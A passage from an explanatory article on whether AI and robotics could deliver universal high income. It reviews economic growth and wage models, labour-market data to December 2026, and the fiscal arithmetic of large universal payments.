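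This could take a long time. By the estimates Restrepo uses, a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. At the upper estimate, eight billion brains perform about 10^28, ten million times as many as the computers. For the labour share to fall to 1%, computers would have to perform about 10^30, a billion times today's capacity. Capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and at that pace a billionfold increase would take about 80 years. Better software, or the much faster recent growth in AI computing, could shorten that considerably.

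Wages can still provide a decent living when labour's share of income is near zero, if the economy is large enough. Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before. If a small cross-section of workers moved to a zone without AGI and kept producing in the old way, they would make what they earned before AGI, and the rest of the economy would lose what they earn after it. If their wages had fallen, the move would therefore raise total output. Competitive markets leave no such gain unused, so total wages can't have fallen.

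The proof covers only the total, so a surgeon could lose most of her income while somebody else's doubled. The zone would also need land and energy. Restrepo concedes that his argument about wages fails if these are scarce, since the zone would have to bid for them against the AGI economy. He replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Tenants may not share in that gain, since they don't own the land they rent.

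How people fare during the transition depends on what is in short supply. If compute is scarce, machines take over work gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, each discovery can suddenly devalue a skill. In podcast notes on Empiricrafting, a host named Seth raised his estimate of the chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI than today only slightly after considering the paper, from 70% to 71%.

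### What the last few per cent of tasks are worth

In 2019, Aghion, Jones and Jones reached a conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that sounds like the opposite of Restrepo's. They simulated an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so that automation approaches 100% but never reaches it. Workers still receive about two-thirds of all income. Machines make the automated goods so plentiful that their prices plunge, and people spend a growing share of their money on the few things that still need human work. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now known as Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. Agriculture's share of the economy shrank in the same way as farmers became more productive.

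Aghion and colleagues disagree with Korinek and Suh less than it appears. They note that capital's share of income can reach 100% if automation runs too fast, which is the race that Korinek and Suh later described. If machines take over the last task, there is no human work left to spend money on, and growth accelerates without limit.

Jones and Tonetti revise this model. In the 2019 version, machines never got better at a task after taking it over. In the new one they do, and the American data that Jones and Tonetti use suggest that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. They then ask how much output would rise if machines did some part of the economy's work infinitely well. Where s is that part's share of total costs, output is multiplied by

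(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Suppose machines did half of all paid work, about a third of the economy, infinitely well. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were 0.3, output would rise by only 18%. At σ = 0.5 it would rise by 50%, at σ = 0.75 it would more than triple, and at σ = 1 or above it would be infinite. Two people who agree about what AI will be able to do can therefore disagree about whether it will make anyone rich, because they assume different values of σ.

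Under the same formula with σ = 0.3, Musk's forecast of an economy several orders of magnitude larger requires machines to do almost literally "everything", as he wrote they would. Machines that did 95% of the work infinitely well would multiply output by about 3.6. To multiply it by ten, they would have to do all but about 0.5% of the work, and to multiply it by a hundred, all but about 0.002%.

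The last few tasks also determine who gets the income. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, labour eventually receives all of it if people must keep doing 3% of tasks forever, whereas capital receives all of it if machines take over every task. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pattern of automation, the two growth paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, and growth is still only about 2.5% a year in 2075. This is the closest economic theory comes to Burry's remark that pies do not expand by magic. When the simulations instead assume that all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks still need people. An infinite income presumably means that the model omits something scarce, such as energy.

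Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Charles Jones, who co-wrote both models, notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a person with a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute. Optimists answer that AI will soon make that decision too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because its author expects automation to come sooner than Jones does. Past data cannot show who is right, because they come from economies in which only people could do the hardest tasks.

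In other recent papers, the effect on wages depends on the model's assumptions. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, up to a point that depends on how much capital each worker has. They estimate that none of the twelve rich countries they studied has reached that point. Similarly, in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages rise while labour's share falls if AI complements workers, but wages fall if AI is a perfect substitute. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), however, weak links do not help workers in the long run. Machines in that model improve as data accumulate. When tasks depend on each other, the economy does more of the tasks that have little data behind them, including the ones people do, and wages stagnate, presumably because doing those tasks supplies the data that machines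 lacked.

### Average income and everyone's income

All these models can produce a high average income, but the average may mean little. Suppose an economy of 100 people produces $10 million a year. Wages are 65% of this, so each person earns $65,000. Ten of them own all the capital and share the other $3.5 million. Then robots take over all the work and output rises tenfold, to $100 million.

| | Before automation | After, with no wages | After, with total wages as before | After, with no wages and a 10% levy shared equally |
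|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Each of the 10 owners | $415,000 | $10,000,000 | $9,415,000 | $9,100,000 |
| Each of the other 90 | $65,000 | $0 | $65,000 | $100,000 |

Average income is $1 million in all three versions of the future, but 90 out of 100 people get nothing in the first, the same as before in the second, and about 50% more in the third. The first is harsher than the models, in which people can always earn what a machine's time is worth. It is what happens if that amount is too small to live on or to make hiring someone worthwhile. Wages in the second are the lowest that Restrepo's proof allows if land and energy are plentiful.

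The owners have $100 million to spend, and they can buy larger houses, rockets and more robots from one another. An economy can run on the demand of ten people, so contrary to a common objection, the owners would not have to let everyone else have money in order to have customers. The gap between the owners and everyone else would probably widen as the owners reinvest. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) draws on an earlier model by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, in which automation affects the distribution of wealth through the return that owners earn on their wealth.

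The levy in the last column takes a tenth of the owners' income but still leaves them about 22 times richer than they were before automation, and it makes everyone else better off too. Korinek and Suh also considered protecting workers by having the government slow automation so that wages keep growing. This works in their model, but output eventually becomes a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

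### Human services, new tasks and cheap goods

There are three common reasons for thinking that workers would do better than this.

One reason wages could keep rising is that people want some jobs done by other people. Korinek and Suh call these jobs "nostalgic", giving priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages rising even after machines can do everything. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) describes what customers would be paying for: a person's presence, as with a therapist; the story of how an object was made, as with a handmade pot; or someone to take responsibility, as when a licensed professional signs off a decision. Laws protect the last of these more than markets do.

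Restrepo doubts that the human touch would count for much. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would refuse a sick child the best treatment because a machine gave it, and they surely wouldn't. But crowds still watch people play chess decades after computers became better at it, and people may likewise still want human workers at weddings.

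If the ten owners spent a tenth of their income on services from the other 90 people, each of the 90 would earn about $111,000, slightly more than the levy would give them. But the 90 would have to please the owners to earn it and would have no income if they stopped, so work would be optional only for the owners.

The argument that new jobs will appear, as they always have, fails under full automation, because a machine that can do everything can do the new jobs as well. Musk used this argument when a reporter challenged him outside the West Wing in September. Korinek and Suh point out that a new job is usually a new combination of old abilities. A "prompt engineer", who writes instructions for AI, has to define a goal, write a draft, read the result and decide whether to try again, all of which people did long before. The argument for new jobs therefore assumes that machines won't be able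 to do everything, which is a reasonable assumption. Even then, the new jobs might not be secure. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), pay will rise in work whose results are hard to measure and fall towards the cost of computing elsewhere, and a worker can drop from the first group to the second as soon as someone finds a way to measure the results.

The best argument is that if robots make everything, goods get cheaper along with labour, so a low wage may buy a great deal. Coey (2025) adds that measured economic growth could be slow even while living standards improved enormously, because the sectors that AI had transformed would make up a shrinking share of total spending.

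Whether lower prices make up for the worker's lower wage depends on what she buys. Suppose she earns $800 a week at $20 an hour, and spends $300 on rent and $500 on everything else. Robots then push her wage down to $4 an hour, or $160 a week, and cut the price of everything except her flat by 90%. Her other spending would cost only $50, so her whole wage would buy more than three times as much of those things as before, but it wouldn't cover her rent. If new construction brought the rent down to $100, she would just get by. Robots can build more flats, but they can't make more land in the middle of a city, and the outlook for wages in Korinek and Suh's model is bleakest when land is limited in this way.

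### Saylor's objection: status and scarce goods

Michael Saylor, who founded Strategy, a software firm that has made Bitcoin central to its business, raised a related problem in August. *Elon Musk says AI will make money disappear* (Fore, 2026) reports that he agreed with Musk that AI could make necessities very cheap or even free, but denied that money would lose its value. "Everybody doesn't get a Hampton's house," he told an interviewer, referring to the seaside towns where rich New Yorkers spend the summer. He argued that if everyone were given a house, someone would want one twice as big, because "we're status-oriented animals". Many New Yorkers pay $300 for a restaurant meal even though they could feed themselves on $3 a day.

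His examples, the Porsche and the beach house in the Hamptons, are both positional goods, like the penthouse that Musk said everyone could have. Robots could build a Porsche for everyone, but it would then stop impressing anybody, and people who wanted to stand out would have to find something else. There isn't enough beach in the Hamptons for everyone to have a house on it. If ten beach houses were auctioned among 100 bidders and every bidder's money increased tenfold, the same ten people would win and pay ten times as much.

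Saylor's examples are a good argument against Musk's claim that money will not matter by 2036, because people would still need some way to decide who gets the beach houses, and the usual way is to pay for them. The examples are a weaker argument against Musk's main forecast, universal high income, because everyone could have excellent food, medicine and housing even if only a few had beach houses.

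Saylor did not mention a darker implication of his point. Today somebody with no inheritance can sometimes earn enough to buy a beach house. Under full automation, a worker earns no more than it costs to rent a robot, and if everyone gets the same cheque, nobody can outbid the people who owned capital when the robots arrived, so the houses would stay in those families. Saylor also has a financial interest in scarcity, because the supply of bitcoin is capped and its price depends on people continuing to want scarce things.

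### Khosla's objection: the politics has to permit it

Vinod Khosla, the founder of the investment firm Khosla Ventures, accepts more of Musk's forecast than Saylor does. When Musk said that money would not matter in 2036, Khosla replied on X that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). He linked to a 2024 essay in which he warned that a small elite might thrive while everyone else faced economic instability. He wrote that the outcome would depend on whether politicians were willing to deal with the "severe redistribution problem" that unchecked capitalism might cause. He favours a universal basic income and wants median income to rise along with the average.

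Khosla invests in AI and so has a reason to praise it, which is why his warning deserves more weight than his optimism. His warning also fits the models. In the economy of 100 people, the median income is zero without the levy and $100,000 with it, though the robots and the output are the same in both cases. Musk treats the distribution of income as a result of abundance, but no model discussed here supports this.

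The ten owners might agree to the levy readily, since they would hardly notice it, but if they refused, the other 90 could no longer put pressure on them by striking. "Today, if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse," Restrepo writes, adding that in a world with AGI nobody would miss them. The 90 would still have their numbers and, where elections were free, their votes. They would be in a much stronger position if they secured a share of the income earlier, while firms still needed them. In Korinek and Suh's example, though, wages are highest just before they collapse, so when workers had the most bargaining power, they would have little reason to think they needed a cheque.

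## Jobs, wages and machine ability: the data up to December 2026

All these models describe what happens once machines can do all or nearly all tasks. By December 2026 AI could do a large minority of freelance computer work, and robots could do a few kinds of factory and household work. American unemployment was low and had fallen over the year. Young people in the jobs most exposed to AI were doing worse than other workers, but economists disagree about how much of the gap AI has caused.

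### Work on a computer

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, such as animating an advertisement, designing a house or building a small video game. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The median project took the freelancer about 11.5 hours and cost $200.

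In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 the best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each succeeded on about 21%.

The 41.3% figure is not the share of jobs that AI can do, because the index leaves out physical work and projects in which the freelancer has to talk to the client or work in a team. Most salaried jobs involve a good deal of such work. The client also has to spend money to find out which 41 results in a hundred are good.

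Suppose, for illustration, that a freelancer charges $200, an AI attempt costs $10 and checking the result costs $30. A client who tries the AI first spends $40, plus $200 for the freelancer if the AI fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, this averages $235, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it averages about $157, so the client saves a fifth and freelancers lose about four projects in ten. The client breaks even at 20%. AI can improve for a long time below that rate without reducing freelance work, and then reduce it sharply within months, so stable employment figures are weak evidence about the following year.

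### Work with hands

Musk's forecast also covers physical work, where the tests are much easier than the jobs. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A simulated robot can fall without breaking anything, and simulated objects stick, leak or tear only if a programmer made them do so. Results also depend on how the model controls the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move.

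Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has tested its robots on real production lines. Its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz with 96% success. A car factory is about the easiest real workplace for a robot, because the floor is flat and clear and the same parts keep arriving. At 96%, a robot that handles 500 parts still fails on 20, and somebody has to deal with those. The success rate doesn't measure speed, which largely decides whether the robot is cheaper than a person.

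Google's results for the previous version, from July, varied widely by task. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a robot with humanlike hands succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb, 36% at screwing one in, 44% at tying a rubbish bag and 32% at a dustpan task. Robots with simple grippers did better, succeeding 74% of the time at general picking and placing and 90% at precise insertion. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* called the robots "slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks".

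Even a 90% success rate per step is low for a job with many steps. If a robot needs ten steps to clean a hotel room and succeeds at each 90% of the time, it will finish only about 35% of rooms without help.

People who doubted robots have also been wrong. One engineer designed a test of household tasks that he expected humanoids to fail for some time, but robots passed it within months. He told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had "wildly underestimated" simple robots with cameras. He had expected that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but robots learned to do both without it. To teach a robot such a task, a person first steers it through the motions hundreds of times. This is practical for a few dozen tasks, but it would be a slow way to teach robots to do "everything".

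None of these tests requires a robot to repair a boiler or lift a patient out of bed on its own in an unfamiliar home. Musk's forecast includes both tasks, but he admitted in October that his own robot's hands were not ready.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is replacing people, job losses should appear first among those who do the simplest computer work, who are often the youngest. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this pattern in monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, roughly how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Software development and customer service rank high. By September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers held steady, and pay changed much less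 than the number of jobs.

Much else affected hiring after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Interest rates had risen steeply, and technology companies regretted how many people they had hired during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for this by comparing workers within the same firm. Suppose a bank has 100 young programmers and 100 young tellers, and high interest rates force it to shrink. If it ends up with 90 of each, the method finds no effect of exposure to AI. If it ends up with 90 tellers and 76 programmers, the number of programmers has fallen by about 16% relative to the number of tellers, and the bank's general troubles can't explain the gap.

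The method controls for shocks that affect a whole firm equally, but not for those that affect programmers more than tellers. High interest rates might do that, since a bank can postpone new software more easily than it can close its counters. A hiring spree in 2021 that brought in too many young programmers could also have this effect. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the decline when they left out technology firms, and also when they left out occupations that people can do from home. They also found that it came mostly in occupations where AI automates the work, and much less in those where AI helps people do it. This is the best evidence in the paper that AI is responsible, because there is no obvious reason for interest rates to affect the two groups differently.

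An August 2026 update to the Stanford study again found that AI was hurting entry-level jobs the most (Slashdot, *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds*, 2026). Brynjolfsson and ADP have also set up a live dashboard to track the effect (Lichtenberg, *'It's not going away'*, 2026).

Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum looked at firms instead of occupations. They used job advertisements to identify firms that had adopted AI, and found that these firms began cutting early-career hiring in 2023, by 22%, according to the summary in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025). Because firms choose whether to adopt AI, the cuts may have another cause. A company that wants to save money, for example, may buy AI and stop hiring juniors in the same year.

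*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar comparison with the government's monthly household survey, up to September 2026. It also finds a relative decline for the young in exposed jobs, but warns that this does not amount to a general loss of young employment. In one set of its estimates, employment changed as follows from the base period:

| | Exposed occupations | Other occupations |
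|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 to 25 | +0.2% | +8% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | +9% | +4% |

By these figures, the number of young workers in exposed jobs stayed the same while the other groups grew, which left them about 12% behind. The estimate for young workers in exposed jobs is imprecise, with a margin of about eight percentage points either way, and other versions of the calculation put the relative decline nearer 7%. Whether jobs disappeared or just didn't increase matters for a forecast of revolution, because people who never got a job, unlike those who lost one, can't be sure that it would have existed.

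Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to either older graduates, who face the same interest rates, or young people without degrees, who are also trying to get a first job. They studied June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work and AI was in wide use. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but had given up looking, which raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points.

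Their result is compatible with the payroll studies. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café is employed, so she lowers the count of young programmers without raising unemployment. An average over all graduates can also hide trouble in a few subjects. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reported that AI had made the job market for people with degrees in computing and related fields as tough as in a major recession.

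Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in summer 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely. AI could explain this, but so could offshoring, because firms can often move such jobs to countries with lower wages.

### Missing jobs and announced cuts

A firm can shrink without dismissing anyone. If 2% of its staff quit each month, about the normal American rate, and it replaces none of them, it will be more than a fifth smaller after a year. Layoffs are therefore a poor early warning, and some researchers have tried to count the people employers never hired.

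The best-known estimate of the shortfall in white-collar jobs comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The report's projection is 33.4 million white-collar jobs today, based on growth from 2005 to 2019. The actual number is 31.9 million, 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

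The figure of 1.5 million assumes the earlier trend would have continued, and the calculation doesn't separate AI from other causes. If white-collar job growth was going to be 0.3 percentage points a year slower after 2019 than before, even without AI, the estimate of missing jobs would fall by about 700,000. The researchers caution that interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap. The April 2023 date is consistent with all of these explanations, since it came five months after ChatGPT's release and near the end of the steepest rise in interest rates in decades.

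In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. Higher interest rates affect every industry, so they don't easily explain this difference. But the effect is also much smaller than 1.5 million missing jobs might suggest.

Employers' explanations are the most direct evidence that AI is eliminating jobs, and probably the least reliable. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. That was 28% of all cuts announced that month. In the first 11 months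 of the year, employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, which was 21% of the total and 160% more than a year earlier.

The *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) shows that total announced job cuts fell by 41% over the same months, to 692,510. More than half of that decline came from government cuts, which fell by 92% because the cost-cutting drive Musk led had raised them in 2025.

The 142,393 cuts come to about 13,000 a month. American employers lay off well over 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, mostly without announcing it, so the cuts they publicly blame on AI are under 1% of the total. Employers may also have reasons to blame AI falsely, since investors would rather hear that a company is modernising than that it hired too many people or has weak sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported such doubts, and advice from Challenger and the data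 firm Lightcast that a plan for cuts should name the work that AI changes. That would be a good test, because a company that has replaced its claims assessors with software can say which claims the software now assesses.

Andy Challenger said that in November consumer goods makers and insurers joined technology firms in citing AI for job cuts, and were tying it to long-term plans for their work, in remarks reprinted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record and slightly more than in November 2008. Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. These companies did not hire programmers by the thousand in 2021, so pandemic over-hiring is a less convincing explanation for their cuts.

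Workers report far more job losses to AI than employers do. In the summer of 2026, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon used the polling firm YouGov to ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). That share of everyone with a job is about 4.9 million people, or 23 times the 214,218 cuts that employers have blamed on AI since 2023. The true number could lie anywhere between the two, because dismissed workers often have to guess the reason and most employers never announce theirs. About 9% of those surveyed also said that AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement, and about 6% said that they had found a job that did not exist before AI.

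### Unemployment, pay, productivity and the labour share

The official figures cover the whole workforce and do not separate the effects of AI from other causes. In November 2026 the unemployment rate was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). For people with at least a bachelor's degree it was 2.4%, down from 2.9%. The figure for degree holders includes only people aged 25 and over, so it misses most of the new graduates whom people worry about.

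Unemployment fell even though about 120,000 fewer people were at work than a year before and the adult population had grown by about 1.2 million. The share of adults who had a job or were looking for one fell from 62.5% to 61.8%. If that share had stayed the same and no more people had been in work, the unemployment rate would have been about 5.1%. Most of the drop in the share had happened by January, when the Bureau normally updates its population estimates, so part of it may be a statistical effect. An ageing population also lowers it. There is little sign that people have stopped looking because they were discouraged, since the number who wanted a job but weren't looking fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million.

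Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* connected the slowdown with high interest rates and inflation, which would hold hiring back with or without AI. But some of the jobs that robots are expected to take were growing. Manufacturing had added 117,000 jobs since December 2025, and hospitals were still hiring.

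Average hourly pay rose by 3.0% over the year, to $38.10. Consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October, by the index Inland News Today cites, so an hour's pay bought about 0.8% less than a year before. AI is not an obvious cause of this drop, because a technology that replaces workers should hold down prices as well as wages. But the figures fit poorly with Musk's expectation that robots will make goods so cheap that everyone can live well.

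His forecast depends most on productivity, or output per hour of work. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, while the labour cost of each unit of output fell, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts growth over the whole year at 2.1%, about the average since the 1940s. In manufacturing, where robots are concentrated, productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter.

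The labour share looks more alarming. It fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 63.9% in early 2000, Crosby (2026) notes in *A new low for American workers*.

AI can't have caused most of this fall, because most of it happened before chatbots could replace workers. The chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that the share has been mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. The drop of 0.9 percentage points in the second quarter alone is more suggestive of an AI effect, but corporate profits rose by 9% in the same quarter, and profits swing a great deal. AI may also lower the labour share without replacing anyone. When technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars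 on chips and data centres, their suppliers make large profits, which raises the owners' share of income.

### What each outcome would look like

Musk's outcome and mass displacement would begin the same way. Employers would need fewer people for the same output, so productivity would grow much faster than usual and the labour share would fall. The two would differ in what happened to people who no longer had a wage.

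| Measure | Towards Musk's outcome | Towards mass displacement | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Far above 2% a year | Far above 2% a year | 2.1% over the year |
| Labour share | Falls, while other income makes up for it | Falls, and nothing makes up for it | 52.8%, a record low |
| What an hour's pay buys | More, as goods get cheaper | Less, as people compete with machines | About 0.8% less than a year ago |
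| Adults with a job | Fewer, by choice | Fewer, against their will | 59.3%, down from 59.6% |
| Older workers in exposed jobs | Leave early in comfort | Lose their jobs as the young did | Holding steady in the payroll data |

Productivity has not taken off, which suggests that neither change has started on a national scale. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI and the Job Market* that AI is "changing work faster than it is changing employment". The labour share and real pay point slightly towards displacement, but both have other explanations. Nothing in the table points towards Musk's outcome. The best-supported effect of AI so far is a relative decline of 7% to 16% among young workers in exposed jobs, though economists can't rule out other causes.

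The announced cuts fall far short of the millions of displaced jobs that Burry said in January would shock him. But low unemployment is little comfort if Korinek and Suh are right that wages can keep rising until shortly before they collapse. The household survey study's data end in September 2026, two months before an AI first completed two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so nobody has yet measured how a model that capable affects hiring.

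## The arithmetic of a high income for everyone

Even if machines can do everything, someone has to fund the payments. Musk doesn't seem to have named an amount, so the estimates here assume three annual payments per adult: $12,000, which is a basic income; $50,000, a modest full-time wage; and $100,000, a high income by today's standards.

### What the payments would cost today

The United States has about 270 million adults. The federal deficit for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 was $1.992 trillion (Harring, *U.S. budget deficit swells to almost $2 trillion for fiscal 2026*, 2026), or 6.2% of national output (Lawder, *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit*, 2026), which implies output of about $32.1 trillion. The government took in $5.4 trillion and spent $7.4 trillion that year (24/7 Wall St., *US fiscal 2026 deficit hit $2 trillion as spending topped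 $7.4 trillion*, 2026).

| Payment per adult | Yearly cost | Share of output today | Compared with federal revenue | Share if output doubles | Share if output grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $3.24 trillion | 10% | 0.6 times | 5% | 1% |
| $50,000 | $13.5 trillion | 42% | 2.5 times | 21% | 4% |
| $100,000 | $27 trillion | 84% | 5 times | 42% | 8% |

Even the smallest payment would cost nearly twice as much as Social Security, the public pension. Abolishing both Social Security and Medicare, the health programme for older people, would save about $2.8 trillion, which is still less than the payment would cost.

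No tax could raise $100,000 for everyone today. Output is about $119,000 per adult, and that includes new factories, replacements for worn-out machines, and the schools and armies that governments already pay for. Taxing only the owners of capital would not raise even $50,000 each in practice. If owners receive about 47% of output, as the latest labour share for businesses implies, a $50,000 payment would take nearly nine-tenths of their income.

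These are gross costs, and supporters of basic income rightly object that many people would pay for their own cheques through their taxes. Suppose three adults earn $20,000, $60,000 and $160,000, and a 15% income tax funds a payment of $12,000 to each of them. The gross cost is $36,000. But after tax the first gains $9,000, the second gains $3,000 and the third loses $12,000, so only $12,000 moves from one person to another. This makes a basic income much more affordable than its gross cost suggests, though the government still has to levy the 15% tax. It doesn't make the $100,000 payment affordable, because that would need a tax of 84% on everything the country produces before the government had paid for anything else.

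### How much growth each payment needs

Suppose Congress was willing to spend 10% of output on the payments, on top of everything it does now. Federal spending would rise from 23% of output to about 33%, which is a lot but not unheard of in rich countries. Americans could then have $12,000 each at once. For $50,000 each, output would have to be 4.2 times as large as it is today, and for $100,000 it would have to be 8.4 times as large. The waiting time depends on the growth rate:

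| Growth per year | Years until $50,000 is affordable | Years until $100,000 is affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73 | 108 |
| 3.5% | 42 | 62 |
| 15% | 10 | 15 |
| 50% | 3½ | 5 |

The American economy is growing at roughly the first of these rates. Over the last four quarters reported in the federal Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP Price Index* (2026), the annual growth rate ranged from 0.5% to 3.4% and averaged just over 2%.

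The second rate, 3.5%, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. It is the growth rate the median economist expected if AI progresses rapidly, a scenario the economists gave an average probability of 14%. Growth at that rate would make output about 2.3 times as large by 2050, when $100,000 for everyone would still cost more than a third of it. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) includes similar forecasts of extra annual growth, 1.5 percentage points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 points from a group that included Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

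The most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* goes much further, with the economy growing by about 15% a year and 32% larger by 2030. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, has described growth as fast as the last row of the table. Output would have to grow by about 24% every year from now to make $100,000 affordable on these terms by 2036, when Musk expects money to stop mattering, or by about 12% a year to do so by 2045, the end of his longer range. No large country has kept up either rate for that long.

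Faster growth may also free less money than it appears to. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated that if AI raised annual productivity growth by half a percentage point, output after 30 years would be about 16% larger than otherwise, and federal debt would be lower by 39% of output. But 30 of those 39 points come from assuming that spending grows more slowly than the economy. For example, pensions already in payment rise with prices rather than incomes, so pensioners would fall behind workers. Over the past few decades, Congress has generally kept most other kinds of spending in proportion to the economy. If that continues, growth won't free much money for a new payment, and the payment will need its own tax.

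If output grew tenfold, as in the last column of the cost table, it would be about $1.2 million per adult, and an income of $100,000 would be about a twelfth of the average. A twelfth of today's average is $10,000, which is less than the basic income. Someone living on $100,000 could still have good food and medicine and live very well by today's standards, but would be poor by the standards of the time.

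### Issuing the money instead of raising it

The economist Sanjeev Sanyal, who has advised India's prime minister, objected that the scheme would bankrupt any government. He is right that no government could finance it through taxes at today's output. But a government that owes only its own currency never has to run out of it, because its central bank can create more. The United States could send everyone $100,000 next week, though prices might rise so much that the money would buy little.

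Musk's argument about prices is the nearest thing he has given to an answer. He holds that the federal government can issue the money because AI and robots will increase the supply of goods and services by more than the supply of money, so that prices will fall. The usual way to test such an argument is the equation of exchange:

MV = PY

M is the amount of money, and V is its velocity, or how many times a year the average dollar buys something newly produced. P is the price level, and Y is real output, the quantity of goods and services produced in a year. Suppose the people on an island have $100 and spend each dollar four times a year on bread, for a total of $400. If they bake 100 loaves a year, a loaf costs $4. If their money doubles and they keep spending it at the same speed, a loaf will cost $8, unless they also double their baking to 200 loaves, which would keep the price at $4.

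The equation is true by definition, since both sides measure total spending. Using it to predict prices requires an assumption about V, and the simplest is that V stays the same. Americans hold roughly $23 trillion in cash, bank deposits and similar forms of money, which puts V at about 1.4. The table shows how prices would change if V stayed at that level and the government paid for one year of cheques entirely with new money.

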